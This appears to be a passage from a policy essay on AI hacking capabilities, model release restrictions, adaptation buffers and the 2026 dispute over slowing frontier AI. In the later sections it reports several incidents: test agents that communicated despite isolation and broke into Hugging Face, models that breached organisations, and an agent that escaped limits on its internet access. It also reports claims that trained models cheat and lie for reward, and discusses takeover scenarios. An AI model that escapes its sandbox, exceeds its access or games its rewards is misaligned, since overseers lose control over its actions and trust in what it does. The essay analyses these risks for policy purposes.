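The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides more independent evidence. It runs two simulated attacks on practice networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both attacks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then exceeded the projections, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber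 capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

Anthropic's restriction protects people only until someone else releases a similar model without safeguards. That model will most likely be open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the trained parameters so anyone with the hardware can run it. The developer cannot withdraw such a model after release, and users can remove any safeguards it has.

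In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between the best open-weight models and closed ones at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On longer simulations, it matched a closed model almost seven months older.

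A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2. In a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, it completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. On a separate test of 41 known flaws, the strongest American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about 20 and Kimi K3 on none, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that the developer, Moonshot AI, has since published the model's weights.

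The length of the lag therefore depends on whether a defender fears a model that can complete the attack occasionally or one that can do so reliably. Kimi K3, which came out a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, could already complete it occasionally but was much further from doing so reliably. Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try ten networks.

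The practice networks in these tests have no defenders watching for intruders, so a success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are. It measured the four-to-seven-month lag against models that came before Mythos Preview, and it warns that this result does not predict how soon open models will match the larger jump that followed.

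Restricting a model may also slow imitators. Developers can train a new model on a better one's answers, a practice called distillation. An American official has accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on cyber tests. Anthropic's safeguards block the most dangerous answers, so a copier would have few of them to train on. The accusation is unproven, but if the explanation is right, safeguards on public models delay the spread of a skill even if some customers get around them.

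### Thompson's doubt about normal technology

The limited release revived an argument about whether governments should treat AI like earlier technologies. In April 2025 Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compared AI to electricity, cars and the internet. They expected people to adapt to AI in similar ways.

The journalist Derek Thompson admired the essay but asked what would follow if it was wrong. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, describes the opposing view that AI systems may soon build better AI systems, which would then build better ones still. He contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. If AI did improve itself this way, dangerous abilities could appear faster than laws and institutions could respond.

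According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson accepts their account of the job market but not their account of the dangers. AI models can develop abilities that their developers didn't foresee, and he thinks this makes AI different from earlier general-purpose technologies. He concludes that AI is abnormal and that this would compel a government to stop companies from selling products it considers too dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that he doesn't say which restrictions he wants.

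Mythos Preview is good evidence for part of his case. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking skill to its general skill at understanding and changing code, so further progress on useful programming may keep making models better at hacking. If a government waits for evidence of harm, the next ability may spread before it acts. But officials also find it hard to restrict an ability that nobody has noticed yet. So unforeseen abilities are a reason to slow releases and test models, and to have defences that work against many kinds of attack.

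### The argument against a single chokepoint

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They concede that attackers can move faster than employers, because a criminal can use a new tool at once, while a company has to reorganise its work before AI changes many jobs. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on what society does to strengthen the defenders.

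They judge how extraordinary a government intervention is by three features. First, it is precautionary, meaning that officials act on expected rather than demonstrated harm. A precautionary intervention is more extraordinary if a less restrictive remedy was available. Second, it limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers and ordinary users. Third, it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers. An intervention can be extraordinary without all three features, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

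Narayanan and Kapoor's main practical objection is to nonproliferation, the strategy of limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability. Limiting nuclear weapons took inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, but governments could control enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equivalent material. Its basic techniques are widely known, and determined rivals can match the best models within months. They consider export controls on advanced chips a modest and defensible way to maintain a national lead, but a poor way to keep hacking tools from criminals who can download an open-weight model.

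A government that wanted to withhold this ability permanently would have to keep adding restrictions. It might first restrict open-weight models, then limit paid access to closed ones, license each release and perhaps restrict where researchers can work. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters of such measures to specify where they would stop. They also call the strategy brittle because it relies on one chokepoint. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train a model, the restrictions could fail all at once, and a country that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

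Opponents of restrictions cite encryption as a precedent for the harm that restrictions can do. In the 1990s the American government limited exports of encryption software, proposed built-in access for the authorities and investigated a programmer for releasing such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of secure online commerce. The precedent shows how easily officials can underrate the benefits of a new tool. It is weaker evidence that releasing a hacking model would be safe, because encryption mainly protects its user, while a hacking model can be used to attack others.

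Older programs that search for software flaws automatically are a closer comparison. Some feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to the software being tested until it crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that these tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and that developers gave them away. Defenders benefited because they could run the tools on their own systems, where they had better access than attackers. But turning a crash into an attack usually still takes human skill. The comparison is weaker for AI models because AISI's simulations tested whether a model could carry out the later steps too.

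Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the adjustment may be painful. They recall a period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI. They want governments to fund security testing for these places and rewards for people who report flaws there. For biological attacks, they would focus on steps that come after someone has consulted a model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures also work against attackers who use no AI.

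*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* had already proposed something similar in 2024. It treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what models can do. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept some limits. They think testing before release, if done well, could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run.

### Why resilience gets less money

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments do little to build resilience, despite its usefulness, because it requires many institutions to cooperate. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to share warnings, and thousands of local bodies have to act on them. This is slow because American government has accumulated, over decades, many procedures and many people who can block a decision. A president can restrict an AI company much more easily, and doing so also feels fair because the company's product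 creates the danger. The British government's slow follow-up to Exercise Cygnus also fits this explanation.

The explanation also creates a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor. If a government is bad at building resilience, a plan that depends on resilience may leave hospitals exposed for years, and a crude restriction may be the only measure officials can put in place in time. They acknowledge that their approach is hard but prefer it because better policymaking would also help with later technologies. A supporter of restrictions could accept this as a long-term argument and still want a delay now.

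### The June order and the recall of Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that included a mild version of each strategy. Developers can choose to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic intelligence and protects government systems, decides which models qualify. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing.

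Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed the signing. He said he disliked parts of it, and *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that technology leaders had called him. The earlier draft had a longer review period, and companies feared that it would delay products or stop them from sharing models with allied governments' testers, according to The Washington Times (2026). The final order expressly rules out compulsory licences.

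The other half of the order deals with fixing software flaws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Treasury must work with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA must also issue binding instructions to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. These instructions don't apply to private hospitals or local schools, so the clearinghouse would have to reach such places by offering help.

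Voluntary testing is only slightly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria. Ten days later the government took a much more drastic step, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both off for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the ban as an escalation in the American use of export controls.

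Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials sent a letter without giving specific reasons. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the demonstration it reviewed found only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

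On that account, the directive clearly had the first two marks. Officials acted before anyone had shown serious harm, and the burden fell on the developer and its customers. The third is more arguable, because export control is an established legal power, but officials used it abruptly and without a public explanation. Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute made the process transparent and fair.

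The government later lifted the controls. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company was offering its latest Mythos model to vetted security teams and biologists. It sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable 5.2, with safeguards that blocked or limited its performance on risky tasks, so only the vetted customers could get its full help with hacking and biology.

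OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra in September. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and the company plans to relax the limits for more defenders through its Daybreak programme. This kind of restriction affects ordinary users less than withholding a model altogether, but it depends on safeguards that Anthropic expects somebody to break eventually.

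### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner offers a way to combine delay with resilience. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and building safeguards into models. Toner agrees that terrorist attacks using AI could be catastrophic but doubts that these measures could prevent them indefinitely.

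She distinguishes the most advanced models at any given time from models that reach some fixed level of ability. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to build, so a government can hope to track the few companies that can afford them. Reaching a fixed level, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, becomes cheaper every year, so a government trying to contain that ability would have to watch more and more people.

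AISI's results show how fast the price can fall. On tasks that both models solved every time, the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task. DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at its developer's advertised price. It did worse on the long simulated attack, so the saving does not apply to everything an attacker might want to do.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, or by forecasting a capability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. They can use the time to help utilities improve their security, get new defensive tools into ordinary products, and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack.

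She admits that a buffer may be too short, because several dangerous abilities could arrive together or a new technique could suddenly improve models that people have already downloaded. She also excludes the danger that an AI system might escape human control, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The agent incidents of summer 2026 made that danger more pressing.

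### Months to copy, months to repair

Project Glasswing is an early test of whether defenders can use such a buffer. Its weakness has been getting flaws fixed. Someone has to confirm that each flaw is real and explain it to the program's maintainers, who then have to write a fix that breaks nothing else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

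The company publishes running totals for open-source software. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, in which Coopersmith (2026) relayed them to a security mailing list. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| Date | Flaws reported to maintainers | Known to be patched | Share patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
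| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

Between these dates, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. The number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled.

The low share partly reflects how Anthropic counts. It sent more than half of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some describe flaws that don't exist, and it probably misses some unannounced fixes. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the records about five months into the project. Where he could compare ratings, Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also found 421 patched flaws in the company's summary but 202 in its detailed list. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but the discrepancy is a good reason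 to treat all the totals as approximate.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw. That average is probably too low, because maintainers had by then fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported, and the slowest fixes were likely still unfinished.

A more cautious estimate from the totals assumes that every patch known by 2 November fixed a flaw that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. On that assumption, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those 1,596 flaws after more than five months. The true share would be lower if any of the patches were for later reports, or higher if Anthropic missed many fixes. Five months is within AISI's estimate of how long open-weight models need to catch up.

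A fix protects a hospital only once the hospital installs it. Anthropic's totals do not cover installation, which can take much longer in places that cannot easily switch off their equipment. Under the software industry's usual convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it or, if a fix appears before then, about 45 days after the fix. If maintainers take almost the full 90 days to write a fix and users take another 45 to install it, about four and a half months pass, which is longer than the shortest lag AISI measured.

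The table shows the longest time a hypothetical hospital could remain vulnerable to a software flaw after it is reported. The hospital updates its systems on a fixed schedule and has just finished a round of updates when the fix arrives.

| Time to write the fix | Hospital updates every three months | Hospital updates every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | About 3.5 months | About 6.5 months |
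| Three months | 6 months | 9 months |

If attackers are four months behind, only a hospital that gets quick fixes and updates every three months is protected in time. If they are seven months behind, three of the four combinations of fix speed and update schedule are fast enough. A restriction that adds three months can therefore help a hospital near the limit a lot, but it doesn't help one that takes a year. These times exclude the months a flaw may wait to be checked before it is reported.

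The same reasoning helps to estimate the value of a longer delay. At the pace of mid-2026, one more month of restriction would have allowed about 100 more known fixes in open-source software. Paying enough engineers to double that pace would have doubled the benefit of each month. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations, which favoured finding flaws over fixing them. Partners can also use the model to write fixes, and the company later arranged more help for maintainers, but volunteers still have to review the fixes.

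Organisations with paid engineers and control of their own code used the time much better. Mozilla fixed the flaws it found, and Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks using a model already on public sale. This suggests that much of the delay elsewhere came from a shortage of people to fix flaws, which a government could have reduced without restricting any model.

In June 2026 Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Applying AISI's lag to the April announcement gives an earlier range for open-weight models, from August to November 2026, though Kimi K3's results in July suggest that matching Mythos Preview may take longer. Some defenders will not be ready by any of these dates. A hospital may depend on a scanner that its manufacturer no longer updates, so no delay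 will lead to a patch. The hospital has to replace the scanner, disconnect it from the network, or be ready to treat patients without it.

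## The 2026 dispute over slowing frontier AI

Toner's argument for adapting to dangerous AI abilities as they spread did not cover loss of control, in which an AI system acts without human direction and neither its developers nor the authorities can easily stop it. In the summer of 2026, a series of incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic made that danger a national political issue. By December, both companies were asking for limits on their own technology, while the White House resisted a slowdown because it feared that China would take the lead.

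### Break-ins, pauses and an essay

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

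Both companies then paused some of their work. In August OpenAI said it had suspended part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, according to Axios, and Anthropic wrote that it had put its riskier training environments on hold for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent in training got past limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models that involved software tools, the Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters, but by December it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*.

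An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had already called for slower development. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted AI companies to admit independent evaluators, coordinate how fast they advanced, and work toward global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match the commitment. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned the same month. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives in a race toward self-improving AI.

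### Washington, Beijing and "super intelligence"

President Trump replied within days that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. He has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese firms an advantage and that federal law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

In late September the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which differ mainly in that the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" where the White House wrote "super intelligence". On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for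 AI Policy* (2026). Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any person, but in American official documents the term can now refer to an ordinary chatbot.

Also on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord, promising internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the administration was considering giving it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do. The Force soon told the companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

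When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest account of what that meant, saying both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

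The terms they announced do not limit how fast either country trains new models. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called for care with the "bad elements" of the technology but rejected any global regulation that might restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine.

On 3 December officials met the companies that signed the accord, which agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

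### The companies' proposals of 30 November

Amodei thought voluntary promises were too weak. In a second essay, published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said that no incident had caused the delay and that smaller experiments would continue.

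UA.News lists five principles that Amodei wants Congress to put into law. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, using it themselves or selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test it and could block its release. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, as bank supervisors do inside banks. The law would limit how far AI systems could build their own successors without people and would slow the most capable models directly. For this last principle, Amodei considered capping computing power but preferred to forbid companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of ability without adequate safeguards.

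Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. A company would have to prove that it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. They suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate it differently. OpenAI also measures it on base models, before the training that teaches a model to act as an agent, so a company could stay below a perplexity limit while its models became much better at breaking into networks. OpenAI did not specify what the government would do to a company that ignored the limits.

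Critics suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that hurt its competitors. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, accused the company in 2025 of frightening people to get such rules. The leak of a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting renewed the suspicion in October 2026. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and privately, whereas this argument was happening in public.

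A slowdown could also help Anthropic's finances. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and only 27% went to serving paying customers, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). Unlike the biologists who warned against mirror bacteria, Anthropic would not give up its own project. But its financial interest in a slowdown doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

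### Loss of control and a Chinese lead

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member and former head of safety at the government's AI testing centre, described the worst case of racing ahead in three lectures in November. In Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he estimates about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed.

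Clayton described the worst case if frontier AI development slowed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that second place would increase "the identified and unidentified risks, particularly from our adversaries". He also thinks the leading country will be better able to deal with the dangers.

Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of losing control of AI by one percentage point and raise the chance of a Chinese lead by ten points. Leaving other drawbacks aside, the slowdown is worthwhile if loss of control would be more than ten times as bad as a Chinese lead. Anyone who thinks loss of control could cause human extinction will say it is that much worse, while someone who expects nothing worse than an expensive cyber attack will probably disagree.

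A Chinese lead might make loss of control more likely if Chinese developers took fewer precautions. If their lead added 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and a slowdown made that lead 10 points more likely, the risk would rise by half a point, cancelling half of the reduction the slowdown had achieved. This is the most persuasive form of Clayton's argument because it applies even to people who care only about loss of control. Its strength depends on how much a slowdown would increase China's chances of leading.

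### How much of the American lead a slowdown would use up

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the available estimates of China's lag. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. ChinaTalk adds about two months to that because American companies often delay releasing their best models. British testers found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which is roughly consistent with Epoch's figure.

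The American lead would probably be longer if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese laboratories recover about half of that lead by training on the answers of American models. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who tires more slowly by riding close behind the leader. Chinese laboratories can also copy published techniques, buy training material after its price has fallen, and steal secrets.

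These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would shorten the American lead. If 16 times the computing power is worth a 13-month lead, each halving of the American advantage in computing power shortens that lead by about three and a quarter months, because 16 is four doublings. The table shows what would happen if American companies gave up part of the computing power they use to improve their models and Chinese companies gave up none. The third column assumes that copying always recovers half of the lead, and the fourth that it always recovers 6.5 months.

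| Computing power given up | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half | Lead if copying recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 9.75 months | 4.9 months | 3.25 months |
| Three quarters | 6.5 months | 3.25 months | None |

The third column is more realistic, because a follower has less to copy as it gets closer to the leader. On that assumption, American companies could give up three quarters of the computing power and still be ahead. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such restrictions would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it, and that the United States could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

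Holding finished models back for longer might harm the United States even less. If American companies kept each model for an extra six months of testing, Chinese laboratories would wait six months longer to copy it. The true gap between the two countries might not change, although customers would see newer Chinese models on sale beside older American ones.

All of this depends on copying, which the companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' reasoning and blocking suspicious users has cut the data that copiers can collect by 90% to 99%. If that lasts, the lead should grow, but a release delay would no longer slow Chinese laboratories much. Anthropic expects copiers to find ways around the barriers. Customers can still see what a model does when it writes and tests code, and ChinaTalk thinks Chinese laboratories have copied most in coding.

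A single pause uses up little of the lead. If every American laboratory had joined Anthropic for six weeks while China carried on at full speed, they would have lost at most a fifth of a seven-month lead. A permanent rule could use up more of it because the delay recurs. Amodei proposes that companies be required to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful new model to help build later ones. If AI does most of the research by then, each generation could arrive two or three months later, and after three generations the delays could add up to more than the present lead. A regulator would therefore have to adjust the waiting period as the lead changed.

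### What a lead of seven months could decide

Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use. A recent scare over encryption gives his view some support. In late 2026, after discoveries by AI companies, eight large companies joined the US government in urging a rapid switch to new encryption methods. Mowshowitz argues that such discoveries would be far more dangerous if American firms, which keep their models closed, were not well ahead. The White House said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

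Whoever finds such a weakness first can warn defenders or exploit it. But replacing encryption across an economy takes years, so cutting the lead from seven months to five would only slightly reduce the number of systems that are safe when the other side catches up.

A lead would be decisive if a country could turn it into a lasting advantage. The usual argument is that AI will soon speed up AI research. If progress became four times as fast, seven months would bring as much progress as 28 months do now, and the country in front might pull away. Christiano also expects much faster progress within a year or two. However, the systems that would make a lead decisive would also be the hardest to control. An official who believes that AI can improve itself this quickly has equally strong reasons to want to be first and to fear the result, while one who expects slower progress should worry less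 about both.

Even a large technical lead takes time to become military power, as York argued about the step from testing a hydrogen bomb to deploying a force. Armies have to build new models into weapons and communications, and train people to rely on them. Nuclear weapons also limit what the leading country could demand. Neither China nor the United States could safely coerce the other with better software unless that software could find and disable nearly all of the other's missiles and submarines.

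### Slowing together

If China slowed down as well, slowing would put the United States at almost no strategic disadvantage. The talks so far have more modest aims. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

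Each government would have to be able to catch the other cheating. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a lot of electricity, so satellites can find most of the likely sites. Satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the building or to records of the work to find out, and both governments guard such information closely.

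The American lead gives the United States some protection against cheating. If both countries stopped and China secretly resumed at its normal speed, it would need about seven months to catch up with the best American models. Inspections that found the breach within three months would leave the United States time to restart. China would have no such protection and would have to trust that American companies, which keep their best models private for months, were not training something better in secret. China would therefore have more reason than the United States to insist on strict inspection.

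Washington can also slow China without its consent by restricting its access to chips. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again, including on data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. The controls make an American slowdown safer by lengthening the American lead, but they give Beijing reason to suspect that a joint slowdown is a way to keep China in second place.

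### What the companies would do with the time

A delay is worthwhile only if people use the extra time. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees to the same work. It has fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers, which makes the models harder to steal. Companies can finish some of this work in weeks. Doing so would make another escape like July's less likely, and better security against theft would also protect the American lead.

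The harder problem is how models are trained. According to Christiano, current methods produce models that seek high scores and sometimes cheat and lie to get them. When trainers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the proposed remedies is reliable yet, so nobody knows whether researchers would need six months or ten years to find one that is. He would slow development now mainly to build the security and institutions that would let governments and companies slow it sharply later.

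That aim is easier to defend than a delay until AI is safe, because outsiders could check whether a company had met it, for example by asking whether it can halt all its agents within an hour or whether auditors can see every training run. Amodei has said he will extend the pause if he is not satisfied with progress by January. He would be more convincing if an independent evaluator decided when to resume, using criteria the company had published beforehand.

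### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

A slowdown would also postpone the benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and better medicine. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones worked out how much risk those benefits might justify. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People choose when to switch it off, after which consumption stays constant and the danger ends.

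Jones compares what another year of growth adds to people's lives with the chance of losing those lives altogether. The rule is to continue as long as

g > δ × v

where g is the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction, and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones sets v at 6 to begin with. The growth is then worth 10%, the danger costs 1% × 6 = 6%, and people should use AI. If the danger were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% and they should never start.

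As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar matters less to them. At some point the danger outweighs the benefit of further growth. When that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they consume more.

| Value of γ | Years of AI use | Consumption when AI stops | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
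| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

With γ at 1, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, they stop after less than five years, and even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of at most about 14%, far below the 50% chance that Christiano fears. Jones also found that people would accept much more danger if AI lengthened their lives, because they would then be risking their lives for longer lives rather than for money.

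Most economists would consider any of these values of γ reasonable, so a government cannot use the model to determine how fast to go. The model does show that two people who agree about the danger can reach opposite conclusions because they value extra wealth differently. Rawls's condition for maximin, that the chooser cares little about gains above a safe minimum, has a similar effect here to a high γ.

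The model also leaves out much of the 2026 dispute. It assumes that one decision-maker controls all AI, so there is no rival, and that the yearly danger never changes, so a delay cannot make AI safer. If safety research halved the danger to 0.5% a year, people with γ at 2 would use AI for 11 years instead of 4.5 and end up three times as rich. Their total risk would rise slightly, to about 5%, because they would use AI for longer.

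### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that no great power would let a rival build an AI system able to dominate the world. If the rival kept control of the system, it would have power over everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone might die. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, and because governments would expect this, none would try to build such a system. The three called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and thought it already existed to some degree.

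They described sabotage that would escalate from spying on a rival's laboratories to secretly interfering with training, then openly attacking power supplies and cooling systems and, as a last resort, bombing the data centres. To keep this from leading to war, they wanted governments to say in advance which actions would provoke them, build data centres away from cities, and let each other see enough to be reassured.

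Critics consider the arrangement unstable. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, but here it has to strike first, based on intelligence reports, at a project that has not yet hurt anyone. The two governments may also disagree about when a strike is justified, because AI improves gradually and the same data centre can serve customers and train a dangerous model on the same day. American analysts badly misjudged Soviet missile numbers in the 1950s, and missiles are much easier to count than improvements in software.

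The threat also encourages each side to act early. A government that expects sabotage will hide its projects, bury them or spread them across many sites. Its rival then has a reason to attack before it finishes. A successful attack might gain only a few months if copies of the model survive elsewhere, and bombing a nuclear power's territory could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

Supporters can reply that states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone writes a strategy for it, so they should agree on limits. That is a good argument for the new incident channel. If the American agents that broke into Hugging Face during testing in July had broken into a Chinese data centre instead, the Chinese government might have mistaken the accident for the start of an attack.

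### Critics of extinction talk

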